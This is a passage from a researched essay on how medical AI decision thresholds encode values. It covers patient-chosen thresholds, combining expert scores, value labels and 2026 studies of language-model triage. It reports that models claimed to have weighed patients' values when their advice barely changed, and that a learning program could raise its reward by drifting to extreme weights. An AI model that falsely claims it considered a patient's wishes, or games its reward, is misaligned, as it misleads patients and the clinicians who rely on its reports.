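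An experiment can avoid that problem by telling doctors the risk. Boland and Lehmann suggest measuring thresholds with and without a risk calculator. If the doctor in the example moved from 10% to 20% once she saw accurate risks, her old threshold would have reflected a mistaken belief about the risk. If she stayed at 10%, either she held a ratio of 9:1 or she did not trust the calculator.

Varied records can help when many rewards fit the same decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a reward inferred from behaviour in sufficiently different environments can be usable in a new one, even if its exact form remains unknown. For ventilation, this would mean comparing hospitals that differ in their resources or in how their patients respond. If doctors took patients off ventilators early only when beds were short, an analyst who knew the number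 of free beds could separate the effect of the shortage from the doctors' view of ventilation.

Finally, defenders can point out that stated preferences have serious faults too. The bowel cancer survey produced ratios in the thousands, which few people would probably act on if they saw the consequences. A clinic can use each method to check the other. If a doctor states a ratio of 4:1 but her referrals imply 9:1, the clinic can show her several patients whose risks are between 10% and 20%, tell her each patient's risk, and ask whether she would still refer them.

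## Whose preferences should count

In the bowel cancer survey, patients accepted 3.4 times as many false alarms as professionals for each additional cancer detected. Even if larger surveys confirmed this gap, a developer who wanted one threshold for everyone would still have to use one group's preference or pick a number in between. In 2022, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued in *Nature Medicine* that developers should not make this choice, because the threshold should depend on the individual patient's values.

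### The argument for the patient

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many diagnostic systems estimate a probability, and someone must choose the threshold that turns it into a recommendation. That choice weighs the harm of missed disease against the harm of false alarms.
2. Patients weigh these harms differently.
3. Respect for autonomy, a person's right to make decisions about their own body and life, favours using the patient's own weights.
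4. Developers should therefore not fix one threshold for all patients. Their software should either show the probability or take the patient's values into account in its recommendation.

The first premise follows from the threshold formula, but a critic can reply that software without a threshold still contains value judgements. Yu and colleagues cite a standard formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for Black patients. The adjustment was meant to make the estimates more accurate, but major hospitals challenged it, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force recommended a new formula that does not use race, to balance accuracy and fairness.

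So a bare probability also reflects the developer's values. But a doctor and patient can still decide at what risk to act, even though they can't rebuild a formula during an appointment, and the objection gives no reason to take that decision away from them too. Birch and colleagues raise a related problem: if the training data were limited or unrepresentative, it may be more honest to report a range than a single number. A patient whose threshold is 10% and whose estimated risk is 5% to 15% still wouldn't know whether to act.

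The second premise is hard to deny, but differences between patients change the decision only for people whose risk lies between the competing thresholds. In the ADNEX data, thresholds of 10% and 20% lead to different surgery for about 76 of every 1,000 women. A clinic therefore does not need an exact threshold from everybody, but for those 76 women the difference is major surgery, so their preferences matter a great deal.

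The third premise faces the most serious objections, because a patient's threshold can affect other people.

### Six decision pathways

Birch and colleagues describe six ways to divide the work in breast cancer screening, where the decision is whether to recall a woman for further tests.

| Pathway | Asks about the patient's values? | What the AI provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
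| A | Yes | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values |
| B | Yes | A recommendation that fits the patient's values | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| C | No | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values |
| D | No | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
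| E | No | A decision from a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| F | Yes | A decision that fits the patient's values | Nothing |

They recommend further research on A and B and have concerns about the rest. In Pathway C, revealing the probability is not enough, because the clinician may apply their own threshold. They object to Pathway F, which does respect the patient's values, because patients don't want it. They cite a Dutch study in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. In their own survey of American patient advocacy groups, most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the image, and most worried that a doctor or an algorithm would hide uncertainty from them. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) reports that patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected arrangements that left the doctor out.

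This objection to F could weaken with time, since it is based on what patients thought in 2022 or earlier. The objection to C, D and E does not depend on opinion in the same way, because even a patient who trusts the machine completely has reason to care which threshold it uses.

In A, the doctor must mentally convert a patient's attitudes into a threshold and could easily revert to the usual one. B applies the patient's threshold consistently but requires the patient to give a number.

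### The risk-value questionnaire

To get that number, Birch and colleagues propose a questionnaire modelled on those financial advisers use to assess an investor's risk tolerance. Patients would fill it in at or before screening. It would cover overdiagnosis, both kinds of error, too much and too little treatment, and the value of extra years of life at different levels of quality. One sample item asks patients how far they agree that it is better to risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than to risk missing a cancer.

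Agreement with such an item is very little guide to the threshold a person would want. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is twice as bad as needless surgery and someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad could both agree, but their thresholds would be 33% and 0.5%. Somebody then has to decide which threshold each answer stands for, such as 5% for "strongly agree" and 10% for "agree". If that person is the developer, the threshold again depends on the developer's judgement.

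A threshold chosen without looking at its consequences can also be badly wrong. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the formula, a 90% threshold means that the patient considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed cancer. That ratio might suit a frail person deciding about major surgery, but few people would apply it to a biopsy. It would be safer to show patients the results of several thresholds and let them choose, as in the ADNEX example with four operating points.

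Birch and colleagues accept that the wording of the questions can influence the answers, and want researchers to test any questionnaire before clinics use it. But framing effects are a weak reason to prefer a fixed threshold, because whoever fixed it also had to think about the errors in some particular way, as percentages or as numbers of people, and the patient had no chance to consider them differently. The questionnaire should also let patients depart from their usual attitude, since a woman who generally hates false alarms may want to be cautious this time.

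Some patients have no settled preference, do not understand overdiagnosis well enough to weigh it, or would rather not answer. Birch and colleagues say these patients still need a sensible default threshold. This is a significant concession, because if 70% of patients state no preference, the default applies to most of the clinic, and somebody has to choose it without knowing those patients' values. The argument therefore supports a default that patients can change, rather than abandoning a common threshold. A reasonable starting point would be the median choice of similar patients who had seen the consequences, but taking the median is itself a way of combining preferences and has its own problems.

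A clinic could reduce the work by asking only people with borderline results. If the default threshold is 10% and reasonable thresholds range from 5% to 20%, a woman whose estimated risk is 2% or 60% would not need to answer. But a woman who gets the questionnaire would know that her scan was suspicious, and might answer out of fear. Asking everyone beforehand avoids this, though many of the answers would make no difference.

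### Costs for other patients

Suppose a clinic can do 100 biopsies a month and already has 100 patients with a cancer risk above 10%. A woman with a 2% risk also wants a biopsy, because her own threshold is 1%. If she takes the place of someone with a 12% risk, the clinic can expect to find 0.1 fewer cancers that month. Her autonomy over her own body does not seem to entitle her to another patient's appointment.

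This objection applies only to patients who want a lower threshold than usual. A patient who wants a higher one frees an appointment, and competent adults can refuse a biopsy anyway. Autonomy therefore supports a right to raise one's threshold more strongly than a right to lower it. A health service could offer biopsies to anyone with a risk above 5% and recommend them by default above 10%. Someone at 7% could then ask for a biopsy and someone at 15% could decline, but someone at 2% would not get one at public expense. The service would still have to justify the 5% limit on grounds other than the preferences of the patients it turns away.

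Infectious disease is an exception because refusing treatment can also harm others. A man who would rather risk untreated tuberculosis than take months of pills also risks infecting the people he lives with.

Personal thresholds also raise a worry about equal treatment, because two women with the same scan and the same 8% risk may get different advice. Defenders can answer that the clinic applies the same rule to both, following each patient's own values, and that identical advice would suit only one of them.

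The case for following patients' own preferences is weaker if those preferences come from disadvantage. People who cannot afford time off work, or whose families have had bad experiences in hospitals, may ask for a high threshold. If women in a poor district chose 20% on average and women in a rich one chose 10%, a model like ADNEX would miss about 7% of cancers in the poor district and 3% in the rich one. Lowering the threshold for the poorer women against their wishes would not help much, since they could still refuse the operation. But a clinic that compared the thresholds of different groups would notice the gap and could ask about the reasons. If the reason is lost wages, the clinic should keep the threshold, and the remedy is sick pay or an evening appointment.

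### Clinicians, hospitals and payers

Clinicians have an advantage in that they have seen both false positives and false negatives many times. A patient who has never had a complication from a biopsy may underestimate how bad it can be. Physicians also notice when a system raises too many false alarms. In the interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, they worried that AI tends to prioritize sensitivity over specificity.

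But someone can know what an outcome is like without having to live with it. Templin and colleagues cite a choice experiment in which patients and providers rated six features of cholesterol drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Providers ranked method and frequency last. Although providers know more than patients about what the drug does to the liver, they don't know more about how much a daily routine matters to a patient.

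Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 American physicians 50 invented cases, each with two medically reasonable options that served different values. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians favoured the same option. The physicians were a convenience sample, mostly from academic centres, and the cases were selected to be hard, so everyday disagreement is presumably smaller. Still, clinicians often have no single shared view. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but switching does not help if every clinic uses a system with the same built-in priorities.

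Hospitals have to supply the biopsies and operations that result from a threshold, and they know what their staff can handle. Payers, unlike doctors and patients, can see what else the money could do. If a lower threshold costs a million pounds for each additional cancer found early, the same million might save more lives in a stroke unit. This is a good reason to let whoever manages the budget set a minimum risk threshold, like the 5% above.

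Saving money is a weaker reason for choosing a threshold when the manager who sets it keeps the savings. Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, says in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that a 3% fall in the share of treatments that insurers authorise could redirect billions of dollars across the system. The article also describes a 2023 class action that accused the insurer United Healthcare of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims. Hospitals that earn money from each procedure have the opposite incentive. A payer or hospital that sets a threshold should therefore have to publish it and the reasons for it, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was chosen for caution or profit.

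### What the Swedish public would accept

In a tax-funded health service, the public pays for false alarms and suffers from missed cases. Most people can also weigh the two before they know whether they will be the patient with the tumour or the one whose scan is delayed by someone else's unnecessary scan. The public is therefore a natural source for a default threshold or a limit on thresholds.

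In spring 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the Swedish public (*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, 2026). About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need referral, deciding which patients with a sore throat need referral, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents saw how well humans perform today and said how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

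For chest pain, the human was a nurse, and the answers were as follows.

| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred, of 100 patients who did not need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The answers for the other two tasks were similar. Both groups wanted the AI to make fewer errors of both kinds than the human, and the public was stricter than the physicians about missed emergencies, as in the bowel cancer survey.

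These figures are not enough to set a threshold, however, because the respondents asked for fewer errors of both kinds without saying how they would trade one against the other. Taken literally, the public's limit of zero means that no reduction in unnecessary referrals could justify missing an emergency. But someone who believed that would have let the AI refer all 100 of the patients who did not need it, and the public set the limit at 50. If no system can meet both limits, these answers don't show which one people would relax first. Researchers could find out by asking how many unnecessary referrals the AI would have to avoid to make up for missing five emergencies.

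In University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says that to build an AI that never misses a serious disease, you can "just make it say that everyone is sick". Something close to this has happened with chest X-rays. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, systems that report X-rays on their own have reached sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. They therefore raise false alarms for 33 to 72 of every 100 people whose X-rays are normal. No test can prove that a system misses nothing, either. If a system caught all 300 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

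Other evidence also makes the physicians' limit of 5% look less firm. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, most Dutch general practitioners would accept a missed diagnosis rate of only 0.1% to 1.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. That is mostly below the estimated rate in current practice, 0.5% to 5.0%. The two surveys asked different questions, and the Swedish physicians had just read about a nurse who missed 16 emergencies in 100, which may have made a limit of 5 in 100 seem strict.

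Even so, a rough picture of public opinion is better than none. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that developers currently set the performance targets for the most part, and that it is often unclear how much they consider the people who will use the system.

### Combining conflicting preferences

A default threshold must represent many people's values, so somebody must combine them. This is fairly easy when there are only two actions. Suppose three clinicians would operate when the risk is above 5%, 10% and 40% respectively. The median threshold is 10%, and using it gives every patient the advice that at least two of the three clinicians would give. For a patient with a risk of 20%, for example, the advice is to operate, and two of the clinicians agree.

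The average is less satisfactory because, unlike the median, it depends on whether we average the thresholds or the cost ratios. The three thresholds average 18%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 4.5:1. But the clinicians' cost ratios are 19:1, 9:1 and 1.5:1, and these average 9.8:1, which corresponds to a threshold of 9%.

With three actions, the median can also mislead. In this invented example, three experts have scored the options for the same skin lesion.

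| | Dismiss | Monitor | Excise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second expert | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Third expert | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A system that uses the medians will monitor the lesion, although none of the experts ranks monitoring first. Two of the three would dismiss it, so dismissal would win a vote against either alternative.

Monitoring could still be a sensible compromise, because it scores only one point below each expert's favourite, while dismissal scores five below the second expert's. But this defence assumes that a point means the same to each expert, and nothing guarantees that. The third expert used only the numbers from 0 to 2. If she multiplied her scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, her preferences and her own decisions would not change, but the medians would become 5, 4 and 0, and the system would dismiss the lesion.

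One remedy is to rescale each expert's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The medians then favour dismissal (1, 0.8 and 0), but the averages favour monitoring (0.67, 0.70 and 0.33). So even with the scores on the same scale, the recommendation depends on the choice between median and average, which a programmer might make without much thought.

Using the median of experts' scores can even lead to an action that every expert considers worse. Suppose three diagnoses are equally probable, and the doctor can operate or wait. Three experts all give waiting 2 points whatever the diagnosis. Each gives surgery 9 points for a different diagnosis and 0 for the other two. All three expect 3 points from surgery and 2 from waiting, so all three would operate. But the median score for surgery is 0 for every diagnosis, so a system using the median scores would wait. Averaging the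 scores avoids this particular failure, but it gives more influence to experts who use larger numbers.

Chandak and colleagues find a similar difficulty in letting several language models vote, because somebody has to choose which models vote, how many there are and how much each vote counts. Yu and colleagues also mention the limits of voting, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950. Arrow considered methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no method can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings: respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to reward tables because points contain more information than rankings, but the experts' scales then have to be comparable.

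These problems are relevant to the skin cancer study, where Barata and colleagues used the median of ten experts' answers in two of the three scenarios. To check how much this mattered, they could run each expert's table separately, as they did in the first scenario, and count how often the median table led to the same decision as most of the experts' tables.

### Letting a program set the weights

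Templin and colleagues propose a different solution, Participatory-informed Preference Optimization (PiPrO), in which a program learns how much weight to give to the community and how much to physicians. In their test, the program predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will keep taking a medicine.

1. A language model turns two descriptions of the same case, one from the community's point of view and one from the physicians', into two lists of numbers.
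2. A small neural network calculates a score from each list.
3. The program combines the scores, using a weight α between 0 and 1, and converts the result to a probability:

   combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

4. The program tries out different values of α and receives a reward when its predictions agree with feedback from the two groups. It then makes the values of α that earned more reward more likely. This is the reinforcement learning part.

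Templin and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and both kinds of feedback, so no patients or physicians took part. The simulated community commented on every case, but some of its answers were wrong at random. The simulated physicians commented on only a sample of cases and were biased towards expecting patients to take their medicine. α fell as the community's answers became noisier, which gave the physicians more influence, and rose as the physicians became more biased. When both were unreliable, α stayed near 0.5.

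The learned weights were more extreme than accuracy required. Predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the program tended to move α towards 0 or 1 if one group was unreliable. In one set of runs, α rose to nearly 1 even though the community had no noise and the physicians had no bias.

The design of the reward may explain this, because α also determines how much each group's agreement counts. Suppose the predictions agree with the community 95% of the time and with the physicians 85% of the time. If the reward is the weighted average of the two, it equals

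0.95 × α + 0.85 × (1 − α) = 0.85 + 0.10 × α

which is highest at α = 1. The program can earn more by listening only to whichever group it already agrees with. Templin and colleagues included a mild penalty for extreme values, but it evidently did not prevent them.

A deeper problem with using PiPrO to decide whose values count is that it learns who is the more reliable informant, which is not the same as how much say each group deserves. Noise and bias in the simulation are errors about a fact, whether the patient took the medicine. If physicians are too optimistic about that, it makes sense to trust them less. But there is no such fact to check when a patient prefers a false alarm to a missed cancer and a physician disagrees.

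Confusing the two could do harm. In the Australian breast screening survey, about a quarter of women changed their answer to a repeated question, probably because they found the trade-off close. PiPrO would treat such answers as noise and shift influence to the physicians. People who are very ill, or who answer through an interpreter, might also be less consistent and so lose influence. A health service that wants patients to have half the say should set α to 0.5 and defend that choice openly. The program could still be useful for the factual part of the job.

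### The Human Values Project and value labels

Two other proposals leave the weights to people and aim to show what those weights are. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect data on triage (sorting patients by urgency) and other clinical decisions. A major part of this effort, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record both what people decide and what they think is right, from many lay and professional perspectives. Recording these separately is useful because bed shortages and other pressures also affect what doctors do.

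*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends studying values by asking which of two patients should go first, because this does not require assuming any overall ranking of the values. It also rejects a single gold standard for triage, because the values involved depend on context. Harvard Magazine reports that in an early experiment, Kohane judged 200 pairs of simulated patients himself and compared three language models' choices with his own. A model that does well on this test agrees with one experienced doctor, so the project needs many more judges. Kohane wants it to cover rural India as well as Chinese and American cities, and thinks developers should adjust models to local values.

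Local values also call for some caution, because an accurate record of local decisions will include local biases. The project can show how communities differ, but a hospital still has to decide which differences to respect.

The second proposal came out of a series of meetings called Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE). Its 2025 conference in Portland, Maine, brought together people from medicine, law, policy and patient advocacy (HMS Center for Bioethics, 2025). University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced the resulting *NEJM AI* paper, which Kohane led. The paper proposes "Values In the Model" (VIM) labels, which would show clinicians and patients what an AI tool tends to favour, such as saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment.

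In an invented example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system tuned by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so his doctor could not tell from either one that money had influenced it.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, compares the labels to food labels and explains that they would separate allocative values, which concern resources and business models, from individual-care values, which concern things like a patient's tolerance for risk. Developers would have to disclose some of the information, such as whether they had trained a system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from testing the system on a large collection of difficult cases. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and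 others would answer the same cases, so a label could show that a system's answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

Such comparisons mean little when a group is divided. In one of the proposal's cases, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and the question is whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians, 53% favored preventing harm and 47% favored protecting her autonomy. A system that chose the tube could be labeled as agreeing with "most clinicians", but that would hide the disagreement of nearly half of them, so it would be more honest to publish the split. One label per system may not be enough either, since in Basu's small pilot study one language model's default advice was more aggressive in cardiology than in oncology. Developers will probably train new models on the test cases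 once these are public, so someone will have to keep writing new cases.

A label for a system with a threshold could be much more exact. For ADNEX with a 10% threshold, the label could state that the system recommends advanced surgery when the risk of cancer is above 10%, and that this treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. It could add that, in a group like the one Wynants and colleagues studied, the system would find 97% of cancers and flag 30% of the women without cancer. The label should also name the people who chose the threshold. For the treatment scenarios in the skin cancer study, it would list ten dermatologists and no patients.

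## Stating the trade-off to a language model

A label for ADNEX can include its decision threshold because somebody chose one. A language model that answers health questions has no explicit threshold, but if it tells one patient to go to the emergency department and another to see a doctor the next day, its advice implies a cost ratio. In 2026 several research groups estimated these implied ratios and tested whether a model adopts a different ratio when its prompt includes one.

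### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health service that OpenAI had released early that year. Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions, and the team varied each one in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. In 52% of emergencies it chose too low a level, an error called under-triage. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two.

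The service did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. Race and gender had no significant effect on its advice, but a cue that played down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7.

The 52% figure comes from variants of only four case descriptions, two of diabetic ketoacidosis and two of an asthma attack. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to 33 errors in 64 responses. The service missed 28 of the 32 asthma variants but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis variants. A physician who reviewed answers for the study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, so part of the 52% may reflect disagreement among clinicians about what counts as an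 emergency.

The answer format also affects the measured rate of under-triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words, it was 50% if the models answered freely and 21% if they had to reply with a single letter. Every free answer that counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a blood test was abnormal. The scoring had no level for same-day advice, so these answers were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". An estimate of a model's cost ratio therefore depends on the prompt and answer format as well as the model.

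### Asking for the risk and the decision separately

A model may miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but still doesn't send the patient to the emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the published cases with other models to separate these two causes. In one query they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In another they asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They estimated each model's cost ratio from the two sets of answers, using the logistic method that researchers use for doctors.

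The main comparison excluded cases in which the physicians were unsure whether to recommend the emergency department or a visit to a doctor within two days. That left 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

| | Emergencies caught | Other patients sent unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| Other models, no stated ratio | 94% to 100% | 12% to 28% |

Suppose a model had the worst of both ranges, catching 94% of emergencies and unnecessarily sending 28% of the other patients. Compared with ChatGPT Health, it would catch 29 more emergencies and send 92 more patients unnecessarily, which is about 3.2 unnecessary visits for each additional emergency caught. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should prefer even this model.

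The models also ranked the patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. One of them, GPT-5-mini, was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. With a stated cost ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the service's under-triage came from an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, rather than from failing to recognise emergencies.

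They caution that a single threshold does not explain the whole gap. At the same false alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. This put it below the model's ROC curve, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The service may not have followed one cost ratio consistently. They also could not reproduce the service, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced a dedicated space for medical records, so the test may not describe what people use today.

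Another of their results makes this explanation less certain. They estimated the default ratios of all the models, this time from 1,248 cases, and the ratios ranged from moderate to strong priority for catching emergencies. None showed the reluctance that they attribute to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's instructions may have made the service more reluctant than the model it used. But the estimate also depends on each model's own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 15% risk to a group of patients, half of whom have emergencies, and sends only patients above 20% to emergency care. Its estimated ratio of 4:1 looks cautious, but it leaves the whole group at home. The same problem of separating belief from value arises with doctors, and nobody can resolve it for ChatGPT Health without getting probabilities from that version.

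Under-triage can also come from a weaker model rather than a higher threshold for giving urgent advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11. Grok also had slightly more over-triage across all its responses (7.3% against 5.3%). A higher threshold would have reduced over-triage, so it cannot explain Grok's additional under-triage.

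### Seven stated ratios

Yamin and colleagues then added a cost ratio to the prompt. They used seven ratios, from 1:100, which implies a threshold of 99%, to 100:1, which implies a threshold of 1%. They ran each of the six models at three levels of reasoning (the working a model writes out before its answer), for a total of 18 configurations.

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
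| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| The same three models without reasoning | Hardly changed, and stayed cautious |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every level | Moved in the right direction, but less than asked |

The Claude models fell short mostly at extreme ratios. At high ratios, this has a limited effect. A model that behaves as if the ratio were 30:1 when the prompt says 100:1 has a threshold of 3% instead of 1%, which affects only patients whose risk lies between the two. At the other extreme, a ratio of 1:10 means leaving at home a patient with an 85% chance of needing emergency care. Many people would be glad if a model did not fully comply, but a hospital that states a ratio still needs to know whether the model will apply it.

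Yamin and colleagues tested the models under favourable conditions. They describe their instructions as plain language, but the prompt they print looks more like a decision theory exercise. It assigns a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, mentions training in decision analysis and asks for the decision with the lowest expected cost. A nurse who wrote "please be careful not to miss anything serious" might get a different response.

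An earlier study by an overlapping team had less success with stated costs. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout four diagnostic tasks, such as detecting heart disease or diabetes. The models could also defer the decision, which had its own cost. Deferring, like monitoring a mole, is best over a middle range of risks. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 10 and deferring 0.5, that range is 5% to 50%. If deferring costs 0.1, the range widens to 1% to 90%. Without stated costs, some models deferred almost every case, as if deferring cost nearly nothing.

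When the prompt stated the costs, the estimated ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little or too far. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so most often. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the cost of deferring.

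A model's decisions are a better guide to how it weighs the errors than the cost ratio it reports when asked. The reported ratios were often exaggerated. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported ratio correctly predicted 24% of its decisions, while the ratio estimated from its behaviour predicted 82%. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%.

### Two tests of whether a model understands the ratio

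Liu and colleagues got a more negative result with four older open-weight models, Qwen-2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion). They turned the records of 768 women into short descriptions and had the models classify each woman's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. They varied the cost ratio over 11 values from 1:20 to 20:1 and worded the instruction in three ways.

With no stated ratio, all four models were cautious. They flagged 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those without it. Telling the models that both errors were equally bad made all four less likely to answer HIGH, as expected if their defaults favoured false alarms over missed cases.

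The team then checked whether the models responded correctly to larger and smaller ratios. They measured the log-odds of HIGH against LOW as the model's next word instead of counting HIGH answers. The log-odds can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

- The mirror test compares a large ratio with a small one on each side. If a missed case becomes 20 times as bad as a false alarm instead of twice as bad, the log-odds of HIGH should rise. If a false alarm becomes 20 times as bad as a missed case instead of twice as bad, they should fall. A model that merely reacts to the number 20 will move the same way both times and fail.
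- The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side. It checks, for each woman, whether the log-odds rise in the right order as missed cases become relatively more costly.

Of the 12 combinations of four models and three wordings, only the two larger models with the original wording passed both tests. In the 70-billion-parameter model, giving more weight to missed cases raised the log-odds of a HIGH answer by 0.71, and giving more weight to false alarms lowered them by 0.24. For a woman with a 50% chance of a HIGH answer, these changes would raise the chance to 67% or lower it to 44%. In the coherence test, this model ordered the ratios correctly on both sides for 78% of women, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 85%.

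Both models failed when the team reworded the sentence without changing its meaning. Under one wording, the larger Qwen model became *less* likely to answer HIGH as missed diagnoses became more serious. In most of the failed combinations, the models responded mainly to the size of the number rather than to which error it described.

The models had the information they needed but did not reliably combine it. The team could read from the models' internal activity which error was supposed to be worse. They could also recover each woman's risk from that activity with an AUC of about 0.83, similar to that of conventional classifiers.

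### Why the studies may disagree

Reasoning is probably the most important difference. Liu and colleagues took the answer from a single pass through the network, so the models could not first write down a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also failed when they had to answer without reasoning. But GPT-5.4 did well with minimal reasoning, so a capable enough model may not need much.

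The models in the triage study were also newer, and they were asked to minimise expected cost, whereas Liu and colleagues only stated the ratio in a sentence. The tests also differ in strictness. Yamin and colleagues fitted one ratio to all of a model's decisions, which averages out odd responses to individual patients. The mirror and coherence tests check only the direction and order of the changes, so a model could pass both while moving its threshold only a tenth as far as the ratio requires.

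It is still unclear how wording affects newer models. Encouragingly, Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they stated the threshold instead of the costs, but both versions were precise and technical. The obvious next experiment is to test the three wordings from the diabetes study on GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues plan to study reasoning models.

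### Values that have no number

Patients tend to say that quality of life matters more to them than its length, or that they want to avoid risky treatment, and they rarely state a cost ratio. Basu added statements of such preferences to an oncology case description and a cardiology one, and gave them to four models. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive the recommendation was from 1 to 5.

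Every response included a claim that the model had taken the patient's values into account. The models' ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift of four points. The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which does not fit its own figures. Statements about risk had the largest effect, and statements about autonomy had the smallest. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did in only 62.5% of the relevant cases.

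A small shift may be correct. If one treatment is far better medically, a patient's mild dislike of side effects should not change the recommendation, and the study has no independent judgement of how large each shift should have been. The ratings also came from the models themselves, and the study used only two cases. The study's most useful result is a warning that when a model says it has considered the patient's wishes, this is not evidence that they changed its advice. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not help. When it was asked to score each treatment against several criteria, one more of eight responses shifted in the expected direction, which could be chance.

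Models also have default priorities when patients' wishes conflict with other aims. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 physicians the same 50 dilemmas. They recorded whether each option promoted or violated autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to these four values, much as a discrete choice experiment does.

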